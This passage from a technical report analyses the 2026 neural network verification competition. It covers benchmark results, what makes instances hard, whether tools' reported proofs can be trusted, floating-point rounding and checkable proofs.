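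Reachability analysis is difficult mainly because errors carry over into later steps. The table shows the results of the crudest version, which calculates the range of each term separately, for the robot that starts between 2 and 4 metres from its line.

| Step | True range of x | Calculated range of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 1.40 to 3.80 | 1.40 to 3.80 |
| 2 | 0.68 to 3.56 | 0.68 to 3.56 |
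| 3 | 0.14 to 3.27 | −0.18 to 3.59 |
| 4 | 0.03 to 2.93 | −1.22 to 4.49 |
| 5 | 0.01 to 2.51 | −2.46 to 6.39 |

The robot gets closer to the line at every step, but by step 5 the calculated range includes the wall at 6 metres. The calculated range first becomes wider than the true one at step 3, when some of the possible states are close enough to the line for the controller to reduce its push and the calculation no longer matches each push to its position. Practical tools keep these matches and calculate much tighter ranges, although they also have to limit how errors accumulate. A certificate check avoids the problem because it covers only one step.

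The verdicts also mean different things. A successful reachability analysis shows what happens from the given starting states up to a given time. At ten decisions per second, a five-second analysis covers 50 decisions, while an hour's drive has 36,000. The analysis can show that the car remains safe beyond the time it covers only if the calculated set at some later time lies entirely inside an earlier one, so that the same states repeat. A certificate has no such time limit, but somebody has to find it first, and a failed search does not show that the controller is unsafe.

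Both approaches depend on the model. In the report on the previous year's ARCH-COMP, Manzanas Lopez (2025) attributes differing results on two benchmarks, a single pendulum and the control of a spacecraft's orientation, to immrax's use of a different abstraction of the problem from the other tools. A verdict is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly which version of the system the tool analysed.

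An engineer can also combine reachability analysis with a Lyapunov proof. Reachability analysis tracks the set of states a drone could be in, from its possible starting states until the whole set lies in the region where the Lyapunov condition holds, and the Lyapunov proof covers the rest of the flight. This works only if both analyses use the same model of the drone's dynamics, or if the engineer has proved a limit on the difference between the two models.

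## Comparing the cases: what separates decided from undecided problems

The regular track in 2026 included eleven of the applied benchmarks, with 901 instances in total. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 883 of them, or 98%, and 740 of those answers were proofs. It also decided all 195 instances of the five applied benchmarks in the extended track. But on four benchmarks that researchers built from standard collections of small photographs, it decided only 498 of 660 instances, or 75%. The applied problems were easier for the tool, even though aircraft, power grids and databases may sound harder than naming the object in a small photograph.

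The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the eleven regular-track cases, based on the counts that Ladner and colleagues report. The second-to-last column shows how many tools, including α,β-CROWN, scored at least 95 on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Nonlinear functions | Proved / refuted / undecided | Tools within 5% of the best | Typical time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
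| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ReLU | 139 / 47 / 0 | 7 | 1 to 2 s |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | ReLU | 6 / 6 / 0 | 3 | 1 to 3 s |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | attention in some networks | 8 / 12 / 1 | 3 | 6 s to 4 min |
| Collins remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 2 to 16 in the robustness properties | ReLU | 45 / 17 / 0 | 7 | 1 s |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | ReLU | 59 / 1 / 0 | 9 | 2 s |
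| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | ReLU | 68 / 12 / 0 | 2 | 13 to 16 s |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | up to 5,376 | ReLU | 93 / 6 / 1 | 7 | under 1 s |
| ml4acopf | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, cosine, square | 62 / 6 / 1 | 2 | under 3 s |
| NN4Sys | 33,000 to 37 million | up to 308 | ReLU, sigmoid | 194 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 0.5 to 75 s |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | sign, max-pooling | 0 / 36 / 9 | 1 | no proofs |
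| yolo_2023 | unclear | up to 8,112 | ReLU, sigmoid | 66 / 0 / 6 | 3 | 2 s |

(Ladner and colleagues list 22,000 to 37 million parameters for yolo_2023. The benchmark has only one network, so the range is probably a slip, perhaps copied in part from NN4Sys.)

Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN failed to give a correct answer on 209 of 3,373 instances, and 207 of those involve networks that take in or generate images. Of these 207, 162 come from the four research benchmarks, 28 from a benchmark of small image classifiers with a limit of 30 seconds per instance, and 17 from the applied image benchmarks in the table. The other two are a power-grid instance and the one instance that α,β-CROWN got wrong on the artificial SoundnessBench. However, the tools also decided hundreds of image instances in seconds, so images alone do not explain the failures.

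### Parameter count

The largest network in the regular track is VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The drone network in LSNC-ReLU has only 275 parameters, but most tools proved nothing about it.

More weights slow each round of bound propagation, but the outcome depends more on how many nonlinear steps a tool can't settle. About 103 million of VGGNet-16's weights belong to a single layer with 4,096 neurons. Multiplying by those weights is linear, so a tool that carries formulas through the layers loses no precision there.

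The properties also help, since some let only one pixel vary. The first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, each connected to a 3-by-3 patch of pixels. If one pixel varies, it affects 9 positions in each of 64 filters, or 576 neurons, and every other neuron in the layer has a fixed value. The affected area grows in later layers, but the problem starts very small. Ladner and colleagues do not state how many pixels vary in each instance, or by how much, so the 18 proofs are only weak evidence about large changes to the whole image.

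Unsupported operations in the network were once an obstacle too. Müller and colleagues report that nnenum could analyse VGGNet in 2022 only after the tool's developer had converted the network's max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, into ReLU layers.

### The number of varying inputs

Tools can decide nearly every instance when few inputs vary. Six regular-track benchmarks let at most six inputs vary: ACAS Xu, cersyve, cGAN, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU and TLLVerifyBench (a set of artificial networks with two inputs). α,β-CROWN decided 390 of their 391 instances. The networks range in size from 275 parameters to 68 million, but a tool can split the input ranges of all of them into smaller pieces.

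A large number of inputs is a much weaker predictor of whether a problem will be decided. Up to 5,376 inputs can vary in MetaRoom, and α,β-CROWN decided 99% of it. In the research benchmark cifar100, 3,072 can vary, and the tool decided 80%. With this many inputs, the tool has to split neurons rather than inputs. It succeeds if the first bounds settle most of the neurons, which depends more on the network and the property than on the size of the image.

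### The kind of nonlinear function

The research benchmarks cifar100 and tinyimagenet use deep convolutional classifiers whose only activation functions are ReLUs. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, left 63 of their 400 instances undecided, compared with one of 69 on the power-grid benchmark, which includes sines, cosines and squares. Unusual functions are therefore no longer the tool's main obstacle.

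Nonlinearities other than ReLU still limit the choice of tools. Six of the eleven cases use only ReLUs, and four of those have at least seven tools within 5% of the best. None of the other five has more than three such tools.

The sign function in the traffic-sign networks is an exception, because no tool proved anything about those networks. Attention, the central operation of transformers, may be another, because it multiplies values that depend on the input and then turns the results into weights with exponentials and a division. The networks in ViT, the research benchmark of small vision transformers, have only about 70,000 parameters. The benchmark's proposers replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training.

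On the ViT benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances (62%). ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported 200 proofs, but that result is disputed. ViT's proposers had excluded instances with known counterexamples, so a fair comparison must also leave out the instances refuted in other benchmarks. With those removed, α,β-CROWN proved 76% on cifar100 and 86% on tinyimagenet, whose networks have at least 30 times as many parameters as ViT's. The networks also differ in their training, so attention may not explain the whole gap.

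### Training for verifiability

The CORA benchmark, from the developers of the tool of the same name, comes close to a controlled experiment on training. Every network has the same architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons. For each of three image datasets, the developers trained one network in the ordinary way and two with methods that take guaranteed bounds into account. The benchmark has 60 property files and 180 instances, so each property apparently applies to three networks.

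In the first 60 instances, the verdicts mostly repeat in groups of three. α,β-CROWN refuted the first instance in 18 of the 20 groups, left the second undecided in 19, and proved the third in all 20, usually in about a second. SuperSimple, which never splits, also proved 19 of those 20 third instances. If each group tests one property on three differently trained networks, then training alone determined whether the property was refuted, left undecided or quickly proved. But training does not always make the properties true, since α,β-CROWN refuted all of the next 60 instances, which presumably use the second dataset.

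Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran 60,000 robustness checks that show the drawbacks of such training. He trained six image classifiers with a method that combines attacks on the network with penalties for loose bounds, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs and TinyImageNet has 200. The fractions give the largest change to each input as a share of the brightness range.

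| Dataset and allowed change | Network | Images classified correctly | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
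| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

α,β-CROWN left 2,994 checks (4.99%) undecided. That percentage slightly understates the difficulty because the total includes trivial checks, where the network misclassifies the original image and that image is itself the counterexample. Excluding these leaves about 36,700 checks. α,β-CROWN proved 69% of them and, assuming it settled all the trivial ones, left about 8% undecided.

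On CIFAR-10, verifiers left a smaller share of checks undecided when the allowed change to the image was larger. The networks in those checks had been trained for changes of that size, which lowered their accuracy from about 84% to 57%. For the smaller change, the wide network was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the standard one, but the share of images proved robust was 5.8 points lower and the undecided share was more than twice as large. Some of those undecided images may well be robust. Kaulen therefore argues that the computation required for exact verification has become a bottleneck, since better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

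### The margin, and how proposers choose instances

Much of the difficulty of an instance depends on how close the property is to being false. Let w be the highest output that the network can really produce in the allowed region, and t the limit that the property sets. Let w + g be the upper bound from the tool's first pass, so that g measures how loose the bound is. Then there are three possibilities:

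- t ≥ w + g: the first pass proves the property.
- t < w: the property is false, and a simple attack often finds a counterexample.
- w ≤ t < w + g: the property is true, but the tool has to tighten its bounds, usually by splitting.

In the drone example with two inputs, w was 16 and g was 6, so the limits of 20 and 16.1 both belonged to the third group.

Allowing larger changes to the input raises w and usually g as well. The hardest properties allow changes of intermediate size. Very narrow properties tend to be true and easy to prove, as in MetaRoom, where the camera movements are microscopic, while very wide ones tend to be false and easy to refute, as with the larger changes to the traffic signs.

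ReluSplitter, the program that makes existing instances harder, increases g and leaves w and t alone. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 2 and 6, so that its ReLU changes nothing. A network can compute the same value as

4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z),

but now both ReLUs receive inputs that may be negative or positive. A tool that encloses each of them between straight lines knows the result only to within 1, although the function is the same as before. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains both original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided all 120 instances, with 96 proofs, while PyRAT proved 70 and SuperSimple only 28.

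The research benchmarks concentrate on the middle range of difficulty. For cifar100 and tinyimagenet, the proposers removed every instance that basic bound propagation could prove and kept a small proportion with known counterexamples. For ViT, they removed the easy proofs and the instances that an attack could refute. The descriptions of the eleven applied cases do not mention removing easy proofs.

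Kaulen's benchmark, challenging certified training, shows how much this selection matters, because it uses the same six networks as his larger study. For each network, he drew two checks that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had remained undecided. In the competition, where the time limits averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN left 22 of these 60 checks (37%) undecided. A random sample of 60 from the full study would have contained about three undecided checks. Selection is probably the main reason the research benchmarks look so much harder than the applied ones. In an unfiltered set of image checks, 95% are solved, close to the 98% for the applied cases.

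Time limits make a smaller difference. Three of the four research benchmarks allow 100 seconds per instance, while the limits in the eleven applied cases average about four and a half minutes. On Kaulen's benchmark, at least three of α,β-CROWN's proofs took between 181 and 481 seconds and would have missed a 100-second limit. More time does not always help, though. Vibecheck took 4.2 seconds to find a counterexample for one instance that every other tool had left undecided.

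By contrast, proposers simplified many applied problems so that the tools could process them. They shrank the object detector, merged a tree of database models into one network, and replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network. Problems that nobody could simplify enough probably never became benchmarks. The 98% solve rate therefore covers only applied problems already adapted to the tools, and it would be wrong to expect the same rate on the next network from the same industry.

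A better comparison would measure the difficulty of each instance directly. *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs instances with known answers and defines "Difficulty Profiles", measurable properties that describe what makes an instance hard. If VNN-COMP published such measurements for its benchmarks, a reader could see whether a high solve rate came from good tools or from wide margins.

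### Where exact search adds something

SuperSimple runs only an attack and bound propagation, so its results give a rough idea of difficulty. Kaulen wrote it partly to find benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish good tools from basic ones. The table compares its results with α,β-CROWN's.

| Benchmark | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Refutations: SuperSimple | Refutations: α,β-CROWN |
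|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| CORA | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| ml4acopf | 17 | 62 | 0 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | 14 | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| NN4Sys | 26 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| cersyve | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| cifar100 and tinyimagenet | 0 | 266 | 68 | 71 |
| Challenging certified training | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

SuperSimple has no results on eight regular-track benchmarks, including some that are easy for other tools, such as the Collins remaining-life networks. On the other 16, it found 93% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 34% as many proofs. A simple attack is therefore mostly enough for a developer who only wants to find faults, though SuperSimple missed some faults on ACAS Xu and the power grid that better tools found. Someone who needs assurance gets much more from exact search.

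Splitting explains only part of the gap in proofs. The proposers of cifar100 and tinyimagenet had removed the instances that basic bound propagation could prove, which largely explains why SuperSimple proved none there. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. On yolo_2023 it proved 8 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 66, but the uniform times of α,β-CROWN's proofs suggest that most of them needed no splitting either. LinearizeNN and cersyve show the value of splitting more clearly, because their networks are small and few inputs vary.

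A benchmark that SuperSimple nearly solves is of little use for ranking the best tools, but the result can still be useful to users. SuperSimple is a basic program that runs on an ordinary processor, and it settles 149 of the 150 MalBeWare instances, so a user needs neither special hardware nor experts to choose the settings for that benchmark.

### Malware, speech and sentences

MalBeWare has three malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs each, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took less than 0.05 seconds. Ladner and colleagues had no description of the properties being verified. The speed of the proofs suggests that these properties allow only small changes to each input. If so, they don't cover an attacker who rewrites or adds whole sections of a program.

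The smart_turn_multimodal benchmark is also undescribed, but its name suggests a network that uses more than one kind of input to decide when a speaker has finished talking. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck refuted all 50 instances, and no other tool decided any. As with the monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu, these results provide no evidence about what the tools could prove.

safeNLP has better documentation and far more influence on the totals. It concerns two filters for chatbots. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires a chatbot to disclose this. The other recognises medical questions, to which a careless answer could do harm. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLU neurons then classifies the vector.

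The proposers generated variations of each sentence that keep its meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the resulting vectors. The property requires the filter to give the right answer for every point in the box. In two dimensions, if two versions of a question had the vectors (0.2, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.5), the box would also contain (0.4, 0.7), which may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample can be harmless. A proof covers all the generated versions, but it doesn't cover new phrasings that fall outside the box or the language model that produces the vectors.

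α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and refuting 662. PyRAT decided 97%. The networks have only about 4,000 parameters.

Because safeNLP supplies 32% of the regular track's instances, it has a large effect on any total that counts instances. It accounts for 56% of α,β-CROWN's refutations. Without it, α,β-CROWN's solve rate falls from 94% to 91%, and the share of proofs among its answers rises from 63% to 75%. The solve rate of SuperSimple, a simpler and weaker tool, falls further, from 46% to 32%.

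The competition's own ranking avoids this problem by giving every benchmark the same weight. With equal weights, α,β-CROWN's 24 solve rates average 93%, but that average still depends on which benchmarks people propose and vote for. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, to 24 in 2026, so a change in the total from one year to the next could reflect only the new mix of problems.

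## Can the reported answers be trusted?

The solve rates so far depend on the tools' answers being right. A refutation is easy to check, because it comes with an input that anyone can run through the network. For a proof, the tool reports only "unsat", and the organisers accept this unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In the 2026 regular track, the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, supplied inputs for 1,182 refutations and no evidence for 1,982 proofs.

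Invalid counterexamples are easier to detect than false proofs. Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 answers in the regular track as incorrect, including those with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished tool by the independent developer David Shriver, gave 955 of the incorrect answers. Shriver partly blames a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. The organisers' script caught the bad inputs by running them. A similar bug in a tool's proof code could go unnoticed, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if a competitor finds a counterexample.

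### Proofs that nobody contradicts

The sampling tool SobolBox answers "unsat", meaning it reports a proof, if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but the tool scored 100 on two benchmarks, LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench.

Bound propagation makes the range of outputs too wide, which is safe because the range still contains every true output. The drone network from the first example has true outputs between 6 and 16, and simple bound propagation gave 0 to 22. Sampling makes the range too narrow. A sampler might find outputs from 6.1 to 15.9 and report that the output never exceeds 15.95, although the input x = 6 and y = 5 gives 16.

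SobolBox scored 100 on two benchmarks. Only four inputs vary in one and two in the other, so its samples cover the input region well. Exact tools confirmed all 79 of its proofs on these benchmarks. On cGAN, where five inputs vary, SobolBox answered all 21 instances and lost points on two. Exact tools had refuted both properties, so SobolBox had probably wrongly reported them as proven.

Across the regular track, the organisers accepted 204 of SobolBox's proofs. If the two penalised answers were false proofs, about 1% of its proofs were wrong. The scoring does little to deter a tool with that record. If e is the share of its proofs that someone exposes as false, the average points per proof are

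10(1 − e) − 150e = 10 − 160e.

The average score per proof stays positive until e reaches 1/16, or 6.25%. At an e of 1%, it is still 8.4 points. Undiscovered errors earn the full 10 points. A benchmark score can't fall below zero, so heavy penalties on one benchmark don't reduce the score on another.

Some of NNV's proofs may rest on conformal prediction, which would mean they hold only with a certain probability. The results tables don't show which method produced each of its 1,028 proofs in the regular track. Most of its proofs on tinyimagenet took between 29 and 39 seconds, and times that uniform could come from either a fixed number of random samples or a single pass of bound calculation. Someone who needs a guarantee for every input would have to check NNV's settings for that benchmark.

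### ACT's 200 proofs

As many as 77 of ACT's 200 proofs on ViT, the benchmark of small vision transformers, have no support from another tool.

There are reasons to doubt ACT's answers. ACT took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on every instance, including those that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 100 seconds. On cifar100, whose ReLU networks are a more familiar type of problem, ACT proved only 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere in the regular track. Three were for ACAS Xu properties 5, 9 and 10, which other tools proved, so ACT must have claimed violations without a valid counterexample. The other seven were on the slanted-digit benchmark, for properties that other tools refuted. The published count doesn't show whether those seven were false proofs or faulty counterexamples.

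None of this shows that the ViT answers are wrong. The benchmark's proposers used 1,000 random restarts per instance to filter out false properties, so many of the 77 may well be true. ACT's developers also describe a safeguard against this kind of error that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the calculated bounds. But the filtering removed most of the evidence that could expose a false proof, and the proposers warn that this version of the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems. ACT didn't enter SoundnessBench, the benchmark that tests for them.

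The unconfirmed proofs also lowered other tools' relative scores. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN's score for ViT would have risen from 61.5 to 100 and Vibecheck's from 55.5 to 90.2, but the order of the leading tools would have stayed the same.

### Counterexamples on the borderline

Even running the network on the input doesn't always settle a refutation. Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating point, which rounds them to a fixed number of digits, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Subtracting first, then adding 1, gives 1. Processors and software libraries add up long sums in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

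Wu (2025), writing for the organisers in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs in the 2025 competition were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore calculated the results twice, once with no tolerance for small deviations and once with a little. Only fifth and sixth place changed, but an engineer with one of the affected networks would have received contradictory answers about it.

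Earlier editions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small fixed amount, so the competition could accept a counterexample to a true property. Suppose a network computes 2x, x may lie between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 2.0001. The property is true because the highest output is 2. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, which gives 2.0002. One tool could then earn points for proving the property and another for refuting it.

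In 2026 each counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers ran the network on that input, using fixed software versions and an ordinary processor, and then sorted the counterexamples by the network's output.

| Output in the organisers' run | Points for the refutation | Effect on tools that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | They lose 150 points |
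| Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | None |
| Misses by more | −150 | None |

The middle row lets contradictory answers both count as correct. This probably explains the contradiction on the cruise-control benchmark, where Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved, but no tool was penalized. Ladner and colleagues list individual answers only for the regular track, so their report doesn't identify the instance.

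The explanation can still be tested against the points. If the disputed counterexample had violated the property exactly, α,β-CROWN would have lost 150 points and finished with at most 340, but it finished with 500. If the counterexample had missed by more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it would have finished with 330 instead of 490. So if the organisers applied their rules correctly, the counterexample missed by 0.0001 or less, which is the case in the middle row.

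α,β-CROWN's proof may then be mathematically right while the network, run on an actual processor, comes within 0.0001 of a violation. If the output were a distance in metres, that would be a tenth of a millimetre, and neither verdict would matter much to a driver. But it does mean that the competition's refutation counts can include a few true properties. An engineer can avoid the ambiguity by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one the application needs.

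### Tests with known answers

Most false properties are weak tests of whether a tool's proofs are sound, because the initial attack usually finds a counterexample and the tool never attempts a proof. Testing soundness requires false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so that the proving part of the tool has to run.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, which includes such properties among its 60 instances on two simple image networks. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed SAT ReLU, whose 100 instances instead encode logic formulas with known answers. Some assignment of true and false values satisfies 50 of the formulas, and the other 50 have no such assignment.

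A small case shows how a network can represent a formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and

ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. A network can add up these values for all the clauses and subtract the total from 1. The result is 1 only if no clause fails. The inputs can also be fractions, however, and a = b = c = 0.5 would satisfy this clause without being a real assignment. A second output can exclude fractions by adding up

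ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

over all the inputs. Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends. A counterexample must bring the first output to at least 1 and keep the second at or below 0, so it exists only if the formula has a solution. This construction uses one neuron per clause and two per variable, the same number as the benchmark's networks.

The table gives the 2026 results. Bright did not enter SoundnessBench.

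| Tool | SoundnessBench: proved / refuted / penalised | SAT ReLU: proved / refuted / penalised |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 / 45 / 1 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 / 39 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 / 13 / 8 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| Bright | – | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| CORA | 14 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 49 / 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 / 7 / 0 | 39 / 50 / 0 |
| n2v | 0 / 14 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 / 0 / 0 | 31 / 34 / 14 |

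α,β-CROWN's penalty on SoundnessBench was probably for a faulty counterexample. No other tool answered that instance, so nothing could have contradicted a proof.

NeuralSAT's eight penalties are more worrying. All eight were on properties that α,β-CROWN refuted, so NeuralSAT either reported false proofs or returned counterexamples that failed the check. On two of them, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with a valid counterexample. If NeuralSAT's answers there were false proofs, they would have earned full points had α,β-CROWN not competed. SuperSimple's 14 penalties on SAT ReLU are ambiguous in the same way, since all were on formulas that have a solution.

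CORA's results on SoundnessBench are good evidence of soundness. CORA found none of the 45 known counterexamples, yet it never reported any of those properties as proved. When a tool makes no error in n independent trials, statisticians usually put the upper limit on its error rate at about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which is 7% here. Vibecheck also reported no false proofs on the counterexamples it missed, but it missed only six, which is too few to show much.

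Both benchmarks use networks with common operations, so they would not reveal a bug in the code for attention, sines or sigmoids, which has probably been tested less. The ViT proposers cite earlier research that hid counterexamples in vision transformers too. Running ACT on such networks would be a fairer test of its 200 proofs than comparing its speed with that of other tools.

### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

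Vibecheck finished second overall without a penalty in either track. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by instructing an AI system and judging the results, often without reading all the code. They used the coding agent Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines several published methods with a branch-and-bound procedure for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new".

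People might reasonably trust such code less than code that experts wrote by hand, although the competition doesn't require a correctness proof for any tool's code, and several tools with human programmers received penalties. Vibecheck reported 1,947 proofs in the regular track, and on 17 of the 24 benchmarks it proved the same number of properties as α,β-CROWN. When both tools prove the same property, a user has more reason to believe the result than if only one had proved it.

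That agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because Vibecheck uses methods from the α,β-CROWN papers and a coding agent may also have learned from α,β-CROWN's public code. The benchmarks were also public before the tools were due, so developers could run their tool on them, compare its answers with those of other tools and fix the bugs they found. A coding agent can repeat this cycle very quickly. A clean record on these networks is therefore weaker evidence that a tool will be correct on a new network with an unusual operation. This applies to every tool in the competition, but more to one that is only a few months old.

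### Real numbers and deployed code

Even a correct proof normally applies to an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after almost every operation.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a simple example, the SoftSign function:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating point, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The drop is only about 0.00000006, but it means that a proof that the function is monotonic does not hold for the deployed program. Small errors can also grow as they pass through many layers. Manino and colleagues note that other researchers have found discrepancies large enough to invalidate many of the proofs neural network verifiers produce.

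The verifier rounds its own calculations too. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, so when it calculates an upper bound of 19.9999999, the true bound might be 20.0000001. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't say the same for graphics processors, which the tool can also use and its competition machine had.

A margin helps with both problems. In the drone example, one cut was enough to prove that the output never exceeds 20, but the upper bound on one half was exactly 20, so even a tiny rounding error could have invalidated the proof. Cutting that half again lowers its bound to 19, which leaves a margin of 1, far larger than any rounding error in a network with two neurons. For a large network, the engineer could estimate the rounding error by comparing the deployed program with a high-precision version on many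 test inputs, but this would not prove a limit on the error.

Another option is to verify the program itself. Software verifiers analyse code, including how it rounds numbers, and engineers already use them on industrial programs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 neural network programs written in C with known answers. The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

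The experiment used the tools' settings from a 2024 software verification competition, and some tools have improved since. Manino and colleagues report that an earlier version of the benchmark led to dramatic improvements in most of the tools within a year, and that the new version has had a more moderate effect so far. Even so, software verifiers, which model the details of a network's code, struggle with very small networks, while neural network verifiers can prove some properties of a network with 138 million parameters but ignore those details.

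The competition's standard file format, ONNX, adds to the gap because it describes a network's layers but not the order in which a program carries out the additions. Two programs built from the same file can therefore give different outputs, and a proof about the file does not fully cover either program.

### Proofs that a simple program can check

A verifier could also return evidence for its proofs. A separate, much simpler program would then check the evidence, and users would need to trust only the checker.

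For linear problems, the evidence can be a short list of multipliers. On the drone's input region, both ReLUs receive positive numbers and the output is x + 2y. To prove that it never exceeds 17, a tool can supply the multiplier 1 for the constraint x ≤ 6 and the multiplier 2 for y ≤ 5. The checker multiplies and adds:

x + 2y ≤ 1 × 6 + 2 × 5 = 16.

The checker does not search for anything, and it can use exact fractions, so rounding in the original tool no longer matters. For a proof by branch and bound, the checker needs a list for every piece and must also confirm that the pieces cover the whole region.

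The storage and checking time that a proof needs depend mostly on the number of pieces. If a proof for an ACAS Xu network used a million pieces, and each needed one 8-byte multiplier for each of the 300 neurons, the evidence would take up 2.4 gigabytes. A larger network with a similar number of pieces could need terabytes. Checking can wait until the verifier has finished, so it need not slow down the search, but the verifier would have to save numbers it could otherwise discard. Proofs that need no splitting take much less storage and checking time because they have only one piece.

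Proof checking also suits some networks better than others. It works well for ReLU networks because splitting leaves only linear pieces. For a sine or a sigmoid, the checker also has to confirm that the straight lines the tool uses as bounds enclose the curve. Attention needs several such steps for every pair of image patches. Unless the evidence accounts for rounding in the deployed program, a checked proof covers only the network as computed in exact arithmetic.

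NeuralSAT's developers have published work on generating and checking proofs, but the 2026 rules did not require evidence for any "unsat" answer. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal. They also plan to explore scoring against known answers where these exist. A false proof on SAT ReLU would then lose points even if no other tool found the counterexample. ViT has no known answers, so confirming ACT's additional proofs would require either another verifier or evidence from ACT that a checker could process.

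## From a solved benchmark to a deployed system

Even if every reported answer is correct, a manufacturer must still judge whether a tool that decides 98% of the competition's applied instances would do as well on the company's own network. That depends on how people chose the benchmarks and adjusted the tools. The manufacturer would also have to fit any proofs into a certification process that covers much more than the network.

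### Reasons to expect similar results elsewhere

The competition has several features of a fair test. All the tools read networks and properties in the same formats, and the organisers run them on machines of equal cost. Each team must supply scripts that automatically install its tool and any licences, and run the tool on a given network and property with a given time limit. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues published the evaluation platform, which reproduces the whole procedure on an ordinary lab server. A company could use it to try the tools on a confidential network without sharing the network.

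Industry supplied some of the problems, and at least one company has brought the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, into commercial engineering software. MathWorks, which helped pay for the 2026 competition's computing, offers its users an example project that takes the ACAS Xu networks from verification to deployment, including a step that checks VNN-LIB properties with α,β-CROWN.

The competition also has a partial safeguard against settings that work only on particular instances. On the VNN-COMP site, the organisers ask proposers for a way to generate instances from a random seed. If the organisers draw a new seed after the teams submit their tools, nobody can fit the settings to the final instances.

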